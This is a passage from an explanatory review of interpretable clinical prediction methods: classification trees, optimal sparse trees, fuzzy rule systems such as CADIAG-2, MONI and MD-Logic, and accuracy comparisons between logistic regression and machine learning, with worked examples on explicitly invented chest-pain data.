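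The search is also greedy, meaning CART picks the best question at each step without looking ahead. Suppose a drug protects people without a certain gene variant but harms carriers. Complications occur in 30% of carriers who take it and 30% of non-carriers who do not, and in 10% of everyone else. If the four groups are equally large, the risk is 20% with or without the drug and 20% with or without the variant. Neither question alone improves the prediction, so CART may start with a weak predictor such as age and never split on both the drug and the variant.

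Cut-points separate patients who are practically the same. In the flowchart printed by Lee and Goldman, a systolic blood pressure below 110 counts as a risk factor. A patient with a reassuring ECG and no other risk factor has a risk below 1% at a pressure of 111 and about 4% at 109, although two readings taken a minute apart can differ by more than 2 mmHg. *Decision Rule Improves Cardiac Triage* gives the limit at Cook County as 100, and with that limit both patients would be classed as very low risk. Fuzzy rule systems make such boundaries gradual.

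A tree also cannot give more different risks than it has final groups. If pruning leaves only the ECG question in the invented tree, 164 patients share a risk of 7.3%, whether or not they are sweating, and the AUC drops from 0.88 to 0.83. Adding questions gives finer distinctions but leaves fewer patients in each group. The 62.5% risk for patients with an ECG change and no sweating comes from 10 attacks in 16 patients, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 40% to 80%.

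### Searching for the best small tree

A computer could avoid greedy choices by comparing all possible trees, but the number of trees grows quickly with the number of questions. With 20 yes-or-no predictors and two questions per patient, there are 20 × 19 × 19 = 7,220 trees. With three questions per patient there are about 760 million, and with four about 5 quintillion. CART grows a four-question tree after examining at most 266 candidate questions. Hong and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Pattern Detection Tree for Symbolic Rule-Based Classification*, note that greedy methods became standard because finding the optimal tree is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

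Faster solvers have since made the search practical for small trees. Like cost-complexity pruning, methods for finding optimal sparse trees minimize the number of errors plus a penalty for each final group. But pruning only removes branches from a tree that CART has already grown, whereas the newer methods search all trees up to a given size, using bounds to avoid checking each one. If the first few questions guarantee a higher total than that of the best tree found so far, the computer can discard every tree that begins with them.

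Billa and colleagues compared one such method, GOSDT, with ordinary trees on 79 datasets. The optimal trees were easier to read because they had far fewer questions and final groups. Accuracy was similar, though slightly higher for the ordinary trees. The optimal trees took about a hundred times as long to train, which hardly matters to a hospital that builds one rule and uses it for years, provided the search finishes. In some formulations the work grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, and large samples can make it unmanageable.

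GOSDT also requires yes-or-no predictors, so someone must choose cut-points for age or blood pressure before the search begins. Its performance depended noticeably on the balance between the two outcomes, which is a concern for problems like head injury, where fewer than 1 child in 100 has the outcome. A tree that is optimal for one sample may not be optimal for another, so the two reread ECGs could change its first split too.

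Hong and Chen let clinicians set constraints in advance. A hospital could, for example, allow only blood tests near the top of the tree and symptoms further down, to match the order in which its staff work. Their method searches for a single rule that covers as many patients with the outcome as possible while limiting false alarms. It suits a disease with one typical pattern better than one that appears in several forms.

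## Fuzzy rule systems in diagnosis and insulin dosing, from the 1980s

The sharp cut-points of a classification tree fit poorly with how people use words. Bohacik and Davis, in *Fuzzy rule-based system applied to risk estimation of cardiovascular patients*, point out that it is strange to call a patient "mid aged" at 55 and "old" at 56. A fuzzy rule system keeps such words but lets each one apply to a patient to some degree.

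Lotfi Zadeh, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the mathematics behind these systems in *Fuzzy Sets* (1965). An ordinary set either contains an object or does not, while a fuzzy set can contain it to any degree between 0 and 1. For example, 10 might belong to the class of numbers "much greater than 1" to a degree of 0.2, and 100 to a degree of 0.95. Zadeh acknowledged that such degrees are subjective.

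In Vienna, the computer scientist Klaus-Peter Adlassnig applied the idea to diagnosis. In *A Fuzzy Logical Model of Computer-Assisted Medical Diagnosis* (1980), he pointed out that the line between normal and pathological laboratory results is arbitrary in borderline cases, and that patients can describe pain only in words. Textbooks are vague too. One account of acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, described vomiting as "almost always" present and very high levels of the enzyme amylase as "almost proving" the disease. The historian Seising (2004) adds that if neither symptoms nor diseases have clear borders, the relationships that physicians draw between them cannot either.

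### From a measurement to a degree

A membership function converts a measurement into a degree of membership from 0 to 1. Adlassnig's function for an increased level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase is 0 up to a level of 80, rises along an S-shaped curve through 0.5 at 90, and stays at 1 for levels of 100 and above.

Suppose an emergency department tests a chest-pain patient's blood for damage to the heart muscle. The hospital counts a result of 14 or less as "raised" to degree 0 and a result of 52 or more as "raised" to degree 1, with the degree increasing linearly in between. (These cut-points are invented, like the chest-pain data.) The patient's result is 40, so it is "raised" to degree (40 − 14) / (52 − 14) = 0.68. A nurse judges the patient's sweating to be "marked" to degree 0.5.

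Zadeh's basic operations then combine the degrees. "Not raised" has degree 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. For two conditions joined by "and" the system takes the smaller degree, and for two joined by "or" it takes the larger. The hospital's experts have written two rules:

- If the test is raised and the sweating is marked, the risk is high (0.9).
- If the test is not raised, the risk is low (0.05).

The first rule applies, or "fires", to the smaller of 0.68 and 0.5, which is 0.5. The second fires to 0.32. The output is the average of the two risks, weighted by how strongly each rule fires:

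(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.32 × 0.05) / (0.5 + 0.32) = 0.57.

This is the simplest version of the Takagi-Sugeno method, in which each rule ends in a number or a formula rather than a fuzzy category, as in the older Mamdani method. d'Acierno, Esposito and De Pietro (2013), in *An extensible six-step methodology to automatically generate fuzzy DSSs for diagnostic applications*, divide the process into four steps: turning measurements into degrees, evaluating the rules, merging their conclusions, and converting the merged conclusion into one number.

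For the same patient, let each risk from 0 to 1 be "high" to a degree equal to the risk and "low" to a degree equal to one minus the risk, so a risk of 0.7 is "high" to degree 0.7 and "low" to degree 0.3. On a graph, "high" is a triangle that rises from left to right and "low" is one that falls. The system cuts off the "high" triangle at a height of 0.5 and the "low" one at 0.32, the degrees to which their rules fired. It then overlays the two shapes and finds the centre of gravity of the area they cover, which is at a risk of 0.55.

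The two methods give similar outputs here, but not for a patient with a test result of 60 and fully marked sweating. For that patient, the Takagi-Sugeno output is 0.9 and the Mamdani output is 0.67. The Mamdani output is the centre of gravity of the whole "high" triangle, which is the highest score that method can give any patient with these categories.

The output also depends on technical choices, such as how the system computes "and". Many systems use the product of fuzzy sets, which Zadeh also defined. The first rule would then fire to 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.34, and the Takagi-Sugeno output would fall from 0.57 to 0.49, without any change in the medical opinions behind the rules.

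Gaps between the rules are more dangerous. Take a patient with a test result of 51 and no sweating. The first rule does not fire. The second fires only to 0.03, but because no other rule fires, the weighted average is 0.05, a low risk for someone whose test is almost fully raised. Each rule looks sensible by itself, so a clinician could approve both without noticing the problem. A third rule, giving a risk of 0.6 if the test is raised and the sweating is not marked, would change this patient's output to 0.59.

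Neither the experts' numbers nor the formula that combined them was based on patient outcomes, so an output of 0.57 does not mean that 57 in 100 such patients are having a heart attack. A hospital would have to calibrate the output on patient data to use it as a probability, as Garcia and colleagues did for naive Bayes.

### CADIAG-2

Adlassnig's model led to CADIAG-2, a program for internal medicine that the University of Vienna developed in the 1980s. In the 1980 design, a physician rated how often each symptom occurs in each disease and how strongly it proves the disease. The physician chose from thirteen answers, ranging from "never" to "always", and the program converted each answer into a number.

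| Answer | Cases in 100 | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Almost never | 3 to 10 | 0.004 |
| Seldom | 35 to 40 | 0.273 |
| Often | 60 to 65 | 0.727 |
| Almost always | 90 to 97 | 0.996 |

The conversion follows an S-shaped curve, so the degrees are not simply frequencies. The answer to the second question also depends on how common the disease is. A hospital using the Leeds program could adjust for how common the disease is locally by replacing the prior odds, but this answer contains no separate prior to replace.

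Ciabattoni, Vetterlein and Adlassnig (2009), in *A Formal Logical Framework for Cadiag-2*, give an example of a rule: if palpation of the liver raises a suspicion of metastases, this points to pancreatic cancer with a strength of 0.30. Cadiag-2 takes the smaller of two numbers, the degree to which the finding is present and the strength of the rule. A clear suspicion or one of degree 0.5 therefore gives 0.30, while one of degree 0.2 gives 0.2. If several rules point to the same disease, the program keeps the largest result. Other rules confirm a disease outright or exclude it. The program applies the rules until the results stop changing, then lists the confirmed diagnoses, the excluded ones and the remaining hypotheses, with reasons.

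Adlassnig, Kolarz and Scheithauer (1985), in *Present State of the Medical Expert System CADIAG-2*, tested the program on 327 cases from a rheumatology hospital. It confirmed the clinicians' diagnosis in 223 cases (68%) and listed it as a hypothesis in another 42 (13%). In 43 of 47 patients with pancreatic diseases, it confirmed the diagnosis or ranked it first or second. These figures are hard to compare with those from Leeds, where only the top-ranked diagnosis counted. A program that lists many hypotheses will include the right one more often, and the success rates do not reflect how many wrong ones it also listed.

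### Degrees and probabilities

Many statisticians thought the approach unnecessary. Dennis Lindley argued in 1987 that probability is the only satisfactory way to describe uncertainty. Fuzzy operations do give wrong answers when applied to probabilities. Among the 200 invented chest-pain patients, 18% have an ECG change and 25% are sweating. The fuzzy "and" takes the smaller figure, so it would put the share with both at 18%, but the true share is 10%. No formula can calculate the true share from the two percentages alone, because it also depends on how strongly the findings are associated.

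Proponents of fuzzy systems reply that membership degrees are not probabilities. Zadeh called fuzzy sets "completely nonstatistical in nature" and meant them for classes without sharp criteria, not for random events. The blood test result of 40 is already known. The degree of 0.68 expresses how well the word "raised" fits that result, which no further test could determine. By Zadeh's rules, the result is also "raised and not raised" to degree 0.32. That would be absurd as a probability, since an event and its opposite never happen together, but it is a fair description of a borderline case.

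This argument supports fuzzy symptoms well but fuzzy diagnoses only weakly, because a patient either has pancreatic cancer or does not, and the doctor is uncertain which. Ciabattoni and colleagues distinguish the degree of presence of a symptom from the degree of certainty of a diagnosis, but CADIAG-2 handles both with the same operations.

In the chest-pain data, 78% of patients with an ECG change had a heart attack, as did 48% of those who were sweating. Suppose these become two rules with strengths of 0.78 and 0.48, and the system keeps only the larger number. A patient with both findings gets 0.78, although 90% of such patients had an attack. A patient with an ECG change and no sweating also gets 0.78, although the true figure is 62.5%. Keeping only the largest number ignores both supporting and contrary evidence. One advantage over naive Bayes is that ticking two boxes for the same ECG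 does not inflate the result.

Researchers later checked CADIAG-2 formally. In *The (Probabilistic) Logical Content of Cadiag2*, Picado Muiño (2010) examined how far its reasoning departs from probability theory, a question others had raised about MYCIN, an earlier expert system. Klinov, Parsia and Picado-Muiño (2010) rewrote the rules as statements of conditional probability and found that they contradict one another. An earlier translation into a fuzzy logic had also turned out to be inconsistent, so the conflicts seem to come from the knowledge base itself, not only from reading the rules as probabilities. Such conflicts are not surprising in a large system. A check of its predecessor, CADIAG-1, found 17 inconsistencies among about 50,000 relationships between pairs of items.

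Ciabattoni and colleagues also argue that fuzzy reasoning is easier to follow. They say CADIAG-2 always gives a justification that users can readily understand, which they count as an advantage over DXplain, a diagnostic program that works mainly with probabilities. They report no experiment with users to support this claim.

The two approaches are compatible if they are used for different tasks. A logistic regression can use the fuzzy degree of 0.68 as a predictor, just as it uses a yes-or-no finding, and estimate its weight from patient data.

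### Rules from experts and rules from data

According to d'Acierno and colleagues, the usual and cheapest way to build a fuzzy system is to ask an expert to write the rules. The expert and a designer must then agree on a membership function for every word, which takes considerable effort. Computers can also learn the rules or the functions from patients' records, but the result may be redundant or hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues likewise found that it is hard to divide measurements into fuzzy categories and tune them automatically unless experts define the categories first.

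Neuro-fuzzy methods train a fuzzy system like a neural network, adjusting its numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. The best known is ANFIS, from 1993. Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025), in *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner*, explain that this tuning often distorts the membership functions until their labels lose their meaning. In the chest-pain example, training might move the start of "raised" from 14 to 35 because that improves the fit. The rule would still read "if the test is raised", but a doctor would misunderstand it. The number of rules can also become very large. With three labels for each of nine measurements, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations, and a system with a rule for each is as opaque as a neural network.

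Genetic methods start with many random sets of rules, keep the best, and recombine and alter them over many generations. They can adjust the rules and the membership functions together and can reward short rule sets, but they are slow because they may have to test thousands of complete models.

For a rule base to stay readable, d'Acierno and colleagues require that it contain as few rules as possible, that each rule use only some of the measurements, and that the fuzzy categories make sense as words. If "raised" and "very raised" cover almost the same range, for example, a reader cannot tell two rules apart, even in a rule base that has only two.

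### How accurate the learned rules are

*Comparative Study of Fuzzy Rule-Based Classifiers for Medical Applications* (2023) compares 16 algorithms on 12 medical datasets with between 80 and 830 patients each. A genetic method called GPR performed well with a short set of rules. It gives every measurement two complementary categories, such as "raised" and "not raised", and needed four rules on average. OIGA, which had the best combined score, produced rules over 200 times as long. GPR's AUC was not statistically significantly different from that of ten of the other fifteen algorithms.

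The study supports fuzzy logic less than its title suggests. Ripper had the highest average AUC, 0.73, and Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues class both Ripper and the tree method C4.5 as "crisp", meaning their rules have sharp limits. The comparison also left out logistic regression and naive Bayes.

Capitoli, Nobile and colleagues (2025), in *Assisting clinical diagnosis with interpretable fuzzy probabilistic modelling*, isolated the effect of fuzziness more directly by using the same tree with sharp limits and with fuzzy ones. Medical experts chose the tree's questions and their order, and the researchers estimated the probabilities from patient data.

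They illustrate the difference with an invented woman of 48 who has an 18-millimetre lump in her thyroid gland and an uncertain biopsy result. With sharp limits at 50 years and 20 millimetres, she falls into a group in which no lump was malignant, so her risk is zero. With fuzzy limits, she counts as "over 50" to degree 0.8 and her lump as "large" to degree 0.8. She then belongs partly to four groups, with weights of 0.04, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.64, in which the malignant shares were 0, 0, two thirds and one half:

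0.04 × 0 + 0.16 × 0 + 0.16 × 0.667 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.427.

Capitoli and colleagues call this the probability that the lump is benign, but their own arithmetic gives the probability that it is malignant. A risk of 43% is a better warning than zero, but it is very imprecise, because the tree has 160 possible paths for 401 lumps, and only five lumps with her biopsy result were malignant.

In the second test, the models predicted whether the kidneys of 2,599 patients with chronic kidney disease would fail within two years. All models used a threshold of 50%.

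| Model | Thyroid: accuracy | Thyroid: sensitivity | Kidney: accuracy | Kidney: sensitivity | Kidney: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' tree, fuzzy limits | 96.9% | 83.2% | 77.2% | 62.2% | 82.5% |
| Experts' tree, sharp limits | 96.8% | 82.2% | 76.9% | 56.7% | 84.1% |
| Logistic regression | 97.1% | 82.7% | 82.7% | 52.2% | 93.5% |
| Tree learned from data | 96.3% | 79.8% | 74.6% | 53.1% | 82.2% |

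The thyroid results are practically indistinguishable, since the confidence intervals for sensitivity run from about 56% to 100%. In the kidney data, fuzzy limits detected more of the patients whose kidneys failed than sharp limits did, but they also gave slightly more false alarms.

Capitoli and colleagues emphasize that the fuzzy tree had the highest sensitivity of all the models. The published figures imply that kidney failure occurred in about 26% of patients, so among 1,000 patients the fuzzy tree would find about 26 more cases than logistic regression but raise about 80 more false alarms. That may well be a good trade-off, but lowering the regression's threshold below 50% would also find more cases, and without an AUC for each model, nobody can tell which would then perform better. Capitoli and colleagues doubt that the fuzzy tree is good enough for daily clinical use.

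Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues tried to make fuzzy rules as quick to learn as an ordinary tree. Their method, published in December 2025, divides each measurement into "low", "medium" and "high", then grows a tree much as CART does. Unlike in CART, each patient counts in a group according to their degree of membership. Each path through the tree is a rule. On large samples, the method was more than a hundred times as fast as a genetic algorithm.

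Across ten datasets, five of them medical, the fuzzy tree needed an average of 10 rules with 2.3 conditions each, against 40 rules with 5.8 conditions each for CART. Its mean accuracy was 76.9%, against 81.8% for CART, but adjusting the category limits to the data raised the fuzzy tree's accuracy to 79.7%. An earlier neuro-fuzzy method by the same researchers, which keeps the labels readable, reached 81.1% with 14 rules, so compact fuzzy rules can come close to CART's accuracy with more computing time.

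On two of the medical datasets, the fuzzy tree was only as accurate as predicting the more common outcome for everyone. In the diabetes data that Garcia and colleagues also used, it was right for 65.1% of the women, and 500 of the 768 women (65.1%) did not have diabetes. In a dataset of 462 South African men, 302 (65.4%) had no heart disease, and the tree was right for 65.4%. CART was less accurate there, at 60.4%. Ten short rules are easy to read, but they apparently added no predictive information on these two problems, and adjusting the limits did not help.

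### Watching for infections in Vienna

Fuzzy sets have had a more modest role in MONI, an intensive care system at the Vienna General Hospital. MONI searches routine records for hospital-acquired infections, such as pneumonia and infections from catheters in large veins. It covers 12 units with 96 beds and reports to the infection control staff, according to *Monitoring of hospital acquired infections in ICUs Vienna General Hospital*, a description by Medexter, the company behind the software.

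MONI's knowledge consists of modules in Arden Syntax, a standard computer language for medical rules, with fuzzy sets added. Ordinary surveillance rules classify each patient as infected or not, so a temperature just below the limit for fever does not count as a sign of infection. *Detecting borderline infection in an automated monitoring system for healthcare-associated infection* (2016) describes how MONI adds a borderline class between normal and pathological. It calculates a daily score from 0% to 100% for each type of infection. De Bruin and colleagues explain in *Assessing the Clinical Uses of Fuzzy Detection Results* that only a score of 100% counts as an established infection, and that two or more consecutive days with scores between 0% and 100% form a "fuzzy period".

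A score of 60% therefore means that the patient partly meets the definition of an infection, not that there is a 60% chance of one. Fuzzy sets suit this task well because it involves measuring how closely a patient matches a written definition. In the developers' own studies, MONI detected between 69% and 96% of the patients who met the surveillance definitions, with a specificity of 93% to 100%. Those figures are for the whole system, which consists mostly of ordinary rules.

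### Insulin dosing

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin and must replace it. Too little insulin leaves their blood glucose high, while too much can lower it dangerously, especially during sleep. An artificial pancreas connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a program that sets the dose every few minutes.

Eran Atlas, Moshe Phillip and colleagues in Israel described such a program, MD-Logic, in *Diabetes Care* in 2010. It uses fuzzy logic to imitate the reasoning of diabetes specialists, who think in terms such as "high and rising". The fuzzy rules are central to MD-Logic but only part of it, since it combines a strategy for keeping glucose within a range with one for steering it towards a target. In the pilot study of seven adults, glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 73% of the time during 24-hour sessions and never fell below 70.

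Phillip and colleagues published a larger trial, conducted at diabetes camps, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013. Fifty-six patients aged 10 to 18 spent one night with MD-Logic and one with a sensor and an ordinary pump, in random order. There were 7 episodes of glucose below 63 mg/dL on the MD-Logic nights and 22 on the others. The trial compared automatic with manual control, so it does not show whether fuzzy rules are better than the equations other artificial pancreases use.

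Some of the same developers founded DreaMed, whose program Advisor Pro gives doctors advice instead of controlling a pump. It reviews several weeks of glucose and insulin records and recommends new pump settings. Nimri and colleagues tested it in a six-month randomized trial of 108 patients aged 10 to 21 (*Nature Medicine*, 2020). Every three weeks, patients received new settings based on either the program or the judgement of physicians at specialist centres. Glucose was in the target range for 50.2% of the time with the program and 51.6% with the physicians, so the program met the trial's standard for being no worse than the physicians. Glucose was below 54 mg/dL for 1.3% of the time with the program and 1.0% with the physicians.

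The abstract of that trial describes the program as based on artificial intelligence and does not mention fuzzy logic. The trial is therefore good evidence for automated advice on insulin doses but only weak evidence for fuzzy rules. It also did not test whether doctors could follow the program's reasoning. Fuzzy rules can be readable in principle, but a doctor who sees only the recommended settings cannot read them.

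## What accuracy comparisons found, from the 1990s to 2026

The accuracy of the Leeds program and the sensitivity of Goldman's tree cannot show which method is better, because the patients, diseases and measures of success differed. A fair comparison builds every model from the same patients and predictors, then tests them all on a separate group of patients. Researchers have run many such comparisons since the 1990s, both among the interpretable methods and against opaque models such as neural networks and random forests.

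### The interpretable families on the same patients

Acute abdominal pain was again an early test case. Ohmann, Moustakis and colleagues (1996), in *Evaluation of automatic knowledge acquisition techniques*, used a database of 1,254 patients with 46 recorded items and 15 possible diagnoses. They trained naive Bayes and six programs that learn rules or trees on 839 of the patients and tested them on the other 415. Six of the seven programs diagnosed between 43% and 48% of the test patients correctly, and the seventh, NewId, did worse. With 415 test patients, a program with a true accuracy of 45% can score almost five percentage points higher or lower by chance, so none of the other six programs clearly improved on naive Bayes. Programs with similar overall accuracy differed considerably in which diagnoses they got right.

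All these figures are far below the 91.8% of the first Leeds trial. The task was harder because the programs had to choose among 15 diagnoses instead of seven, with an average of only 56 training patients per diagnosis.

Single trees have done worse against logistic regression. In *Regression trees for predicting mortality in patients with cardiovascular disease*, Austin, Lee and colleagues (2012) predicted death within 30 days of admission to hospitals in Ontario. They built their models on patients treated between 1999 and 2001 (9,298 with a heart attack and 8,240 with heart failure) and tested them on patients treated in 2004 and 2005 (6,932 with a heart attack and 7,608 with heart failure). About one patient in ten died. The table gives the results for the later patients. A calibration slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too moderate.

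| Model | Heart attack: AUC | Heart attack: slope | Heart failure: AUC | Heart failure: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 0.767 | 0.90 | 0.661 | 0.89 |
| 100 averaged trees | 0.820 | 1.17 | 0.725 | 1.22 |
| Random forest | 0.843 | 1.02 | 0.764 | 0.95 |
| Boosted trees | 0.852 | 1.04 | 0.777 | 1.11 |
| Logistic regression | 0.852 | 1.00 | 0.781 | 1.03 |
| Logistic regression with curves | 0.858 | 0.99 | 0.786 | 0.99 |

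The tree for heart attacks could give only eight risks, from 4% to 55%, while logistic regression gave risks from 0.1% to 96%. For a patient with typical values on everything else, the tree's predicted risk changed at only one age. Blood pressure, heart rate, glucose and creatinine (a measure of kidney function) had no effect on that patient's predicted risk, because the tree either didn't use them or used them only on another branch. Even GRACE, an existing bedside score with five predictors, ranked the heart-attack patients much better than the tree did, with an AUC of 0.826. Austin had already found in 2007 that single trees were less accurate than regression for this outcome.

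The gap is smaller for some other problems. For knee osteoarthritis, *Comparative Analysis for Computer-Based Decision Support* reports that logistic regression, two kinds of tree and a neural network discriminated about equally well. The researchers thought this was probably because the data were noisy and contained only weak nonlinear effects and interactions, so there was little extra structure for the more flexible methods to model.

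Few comparisons include fuzzy rules. *Behavior of Various Machine Learning Models in the Face of Noisy Data* (Blechner, 2005), a course project at MIT, compared fuzzy rules, fuzzy trees, neural networks and logistic regression on 569 needle samples of breast tissue, using measurements of the cell nuclei made by image software. Every model had an AUC of at least 0.947 on the 189 samples kept for testing, and each type did better with three selected measurements than with all thirty. Garcia and colleagues' naive Bayes reached 0.984 on the same tumour data. These tumours are too easy to classify to show much difference between the model families.

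Blechner expected fuzzy models to tolerate measurement errors better than the others, and tested this by adding random noise to the test data. With three measurements, the fuzzy tree still had an AUC of nearly 0.9 at the highest noise level. The fuzzy rules were much less resistant, so Blechner concluded that the results did not support the hypothesis. The tree's success may have had little to do with fuzziness. Blechner added noise of the same size to every measurement, whatever its units, and one of the three was the area of the largest nuclei, which averaged 559 in benign samples and 1,422 in cancers. Noise with a standard deviation of 100 leaves most of that difference intact, so any model that relied mainly on area would have stayed accurate.

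The benchmark by Billa and colleagues, whose 79 datasets come from medicine and other fields, covers far more problems. It scores models by F1, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

In the invented chest-pain data, treating every ECG change as a heart attack has a precision of 28/36 (78%) and a sensitivity of 28/40 (70%), which gives an F1 of 0.74.

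Explainable boosting machines, a recent type of generalized additive model, scored slightly higher than the other methods. Naive Bayes did poorly on most datasets. The scores of logistic regression, ordinary trees, optimal trees and the other methods overlapped too much for a stable ranking. Billa and colleagues found the same using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so the result does not depend on turning probabilities into yes-or-no answers.

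Billa and colleagues also tried to predict which model would perform best from properties of the data, such as the number of cases and predictors, but this almost never worked. The only clear pattern was that logistic regression ranked higher, and ordinary trees lower, when one predictor alone separated the two outcomes well. They therefore advise developers to fit several models and compare them.

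### How the size of the sample affects the result

Naive Bayes was as accurate as the methods it was compared with in 1996 but less accurate in 2026, and sample size may be part of the reason. In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) compared naive Bayes with logistic regression in theory and in experiments. They found that logistic regression makes fewer errors once it has enough data, but that naive Bayes can approach its own, higher error rate with far fewer cases. Naive Bayes can therefore be the more accurate of the two when the sample is small.

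With enough data, logistic regression is more accurate than naive Bayes because it can compensate for findings that repeat each other, such as the two boxes for the same ECG. Naive Bayes counts such evidence twice, no matter how many patient records the hospital collects.

Naive Bayes learns from fewer cases because it estimates each finding separately. For example, it estimates how often heart attack patients sweat by counting those who do, regardless of their other findings. Logistic regression estimates all its weights together, so an error in one leads to errors in others. In Ng and Jordan's analysis, the number of cases needed to come close to the method's accuracy limit grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors for naive Bayes, but in proportion to the number of predictors for logistic regression. Going from 10 predictors to 1,000 would roughly triple the number of cases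 needed for naive Bayes and multiply it by 100 for logistic regression.

The studies of abdominal pain fit this pattern. Naive Bayes was competitive in the study by Ohmann and colleagues, which had few patients per diagnosis. Séroussi had 6,916 patients, enough for a model with interactions to outperform naive Bayes. However, Xue and Titterington ran further experiments and simulations in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"* and doubted that the two regimes appear reliably. The theory also covers only the share of cases a model misclassifies, not the overconfident probabilities naive Bayes produces when findings overlap.

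Single trees use data less efficiently than either method. Logistic regression uses every patient to estimate every weight, while each question in a tree is chosen using only the patients who reach it. If a tree starts with 1,000 patients and each question divides them evenly, the fourth question on any path is based on 125 patients. At a death rate of 10%, only 12 or 13 of them would have died, which helps explain why trees are so unstable.

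The averaged trees in Austin and colleagues' study show how much of the problem comes from this instability. The researchers drew 100 random samples from their patients, with replacement, grew a tree on each, and averaged the predictions. For heart attacks, the AUC rose from 0.767 to 0.820. Suppose that a single tree's prediction for a patient has variance σ² from one sample to another, and that the predictions of any two trees have correlation ρ. The average of B trees then has variance

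ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / B.

Averaging 100 trees with a correlation of 0.6 reduces the variance by about 40% compared with a single tree. Adding more trees hardly helps, because the part of the variance due to the correlation does not depend on the number of trees. A random forest lowers the correlation by letting each split use only a few randomly chosen predictors. At a correlation of 0.3, the variance falls by about 70%. Averaging also smooths the sharp steps in a single tree's predictions.

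Boosting adds small trees one after another, each correcting the errors that remain. Austin and colleagues considered sequences of 10,000 trees and found boosting about as accurate as logistic regression. Logistic regression with a curve for each measurement and no interaction terms was slightly more accurate than both.

### The 2019 review of 71 studies

On the patients used to build the heart-attack models, boosted trees had a higher AUC (0.875) than logistic regression with curves (0.862). The ranking reversed on the later patients, with 0.852 for boosted trees and 0.858 for logistic regression. A flexible model can fit more of the chance patterns in the data used to build it, so testing on the same data favours it.

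In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) examined how much such flaws had affected the literature. They collected 71 studies, published between January 2016 and August 2017, that compared logistic regression with machine learning for a yes-or-no clinical outcome. They counted penalized regression as logistic regression. The studies had medians of 1,250 patients, 19 candidate predictors and 8 events per predictor. The machine-learning methods were mostly classification trees, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines, which separate the two outcomes with a boundary that may be curved.

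For each of 282 comparisons, Christodoulou and colleagues looked for five possible sources of bias:

- The study validated a model badly or did not explain how.
- Only one of the models went through a selection of predictors based on the data.
- The models treated continuous measurements differently, for instance by dividing them into bands for one model only.
- The models had different candidate predictors.
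- Only one of the models had a correction for a rare outcome.

A comparison counted as low-risk only if it was clearly free of all five. The most common problem was biased or unclear validation, which affected 48 of the 71 studies. Researchers often used all the patients, including those meant for testing, to choose predictors or adjust the model's settings.

The review measures differences in logit AUC, which is ln[AUC / (1 − AUC)], because AUC cannot exceed 1. In the 137 comparisons at high risk of bias, machine learning was ahead by 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.47), which is the difference between an AUC of 0.80 and one of 0.85. In the 145 comparisons at low risk, the difference was 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18). If logistic regression had an AUC of 0.80, this interval would correspond to an AUC of 0.77 to 0.83 for machine learning, so either method could still have a modest advantage.

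Single trees did worse than the other machine-learning methods, which performed similarly to one another. Because the review counted trees as machine learning, the average difference of zero probably understates how well the opaque methods did. But many studies used a rather crude logistic regression. Twenty divided some or all measurements into bands, only seven checked for curved relationships, and only eight mentioned interactions.

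The comparison is also almost entirely about how well the models rank patients by risk. The researchers did not discuss calibration in 56 of the studies (79%), and only one study used decision curve analysis.

*Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction* (2025) found a similar result in 28 studies, 14 of which had results that could be pooled. The pooled AUC was 0.75 for logistic regression and 0.76 for machine learning, and the difference in logit AUC was 0.13 (−0.11 to 0.37). The machine-learning figure uses the best model from each study, chosen after seeing the results, which favors machine learning by chance alone. Even with this advantage, the difference was not significant. Three quarters of the studies were at high risk of bias, and none assessed calibration.

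### Accuracy that comes from the wrong predictors

Even in a careful comparison, target leakage, the use of a predictor that is a consequence of the outcome, can make the AUC too high for every model. Suppose the chest-pain data also recorded whether the patient had received emergency treatment to reopen a blocked coronary artery. Nearly everyone who had the treatment would have had a heart attack, so using it as a predictor would raise the AUC close to 1. But the model would be useless when a patient arrives, because nobody has had the treatment yet.

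Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of target leakage in an American telephone survey, in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They trained ten models to identify which of 442,067 respondents had reported ever having a heart attack; about 25,000 had. Earlier studies of this survey had repeatedly reported AUCs near 0.89. The researchers first gave the models all 39 predictors. They then removed two that often follow a heart attack: a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and a CT scan of the chest. In a stricter test, they kept only 15 predictors that people can report without having seen a doctor.

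| Model | 39 predictors | 37 predictors | 15 predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.891 | 0.8405 | 0.819 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.893 | 0.8430 | 0.823 |
| Random forest | 0.891 | 0.8407 | 0.818 |
| Boosted trees (CatBoost) | 0.893 | 0.8439 | 0.822 |
| Neural network | 0.893 | 0.8432 | 0.822 |
| Tabular foundation model (TabICL) | 0.893 | 0.8440 | 0.822 |

Removing the two predictors lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05. The ten models then differed by at most 0.0045, so removing the predictors affected AUC about eleven times as much as the choice of model did. Bin Tareaf and colleagues had decided beforehand that a difference of less than 0.005 would be unimportant. By that standard, the explainable boosting machine was no worse than any alternative. It calculated risks for 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

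The remaining AUC of 0.84 may still overstate how well future heart attacks can be predicted. The outcome is a past attack, and that attack may have worsened another predictor, the respondent's general health. The comparison between models is sounder, since all of them had the same information. When the researchers applied the models, without refitting them, to 430,755 people surveyed in 2023, the AUCs changed by no more than 0.002.

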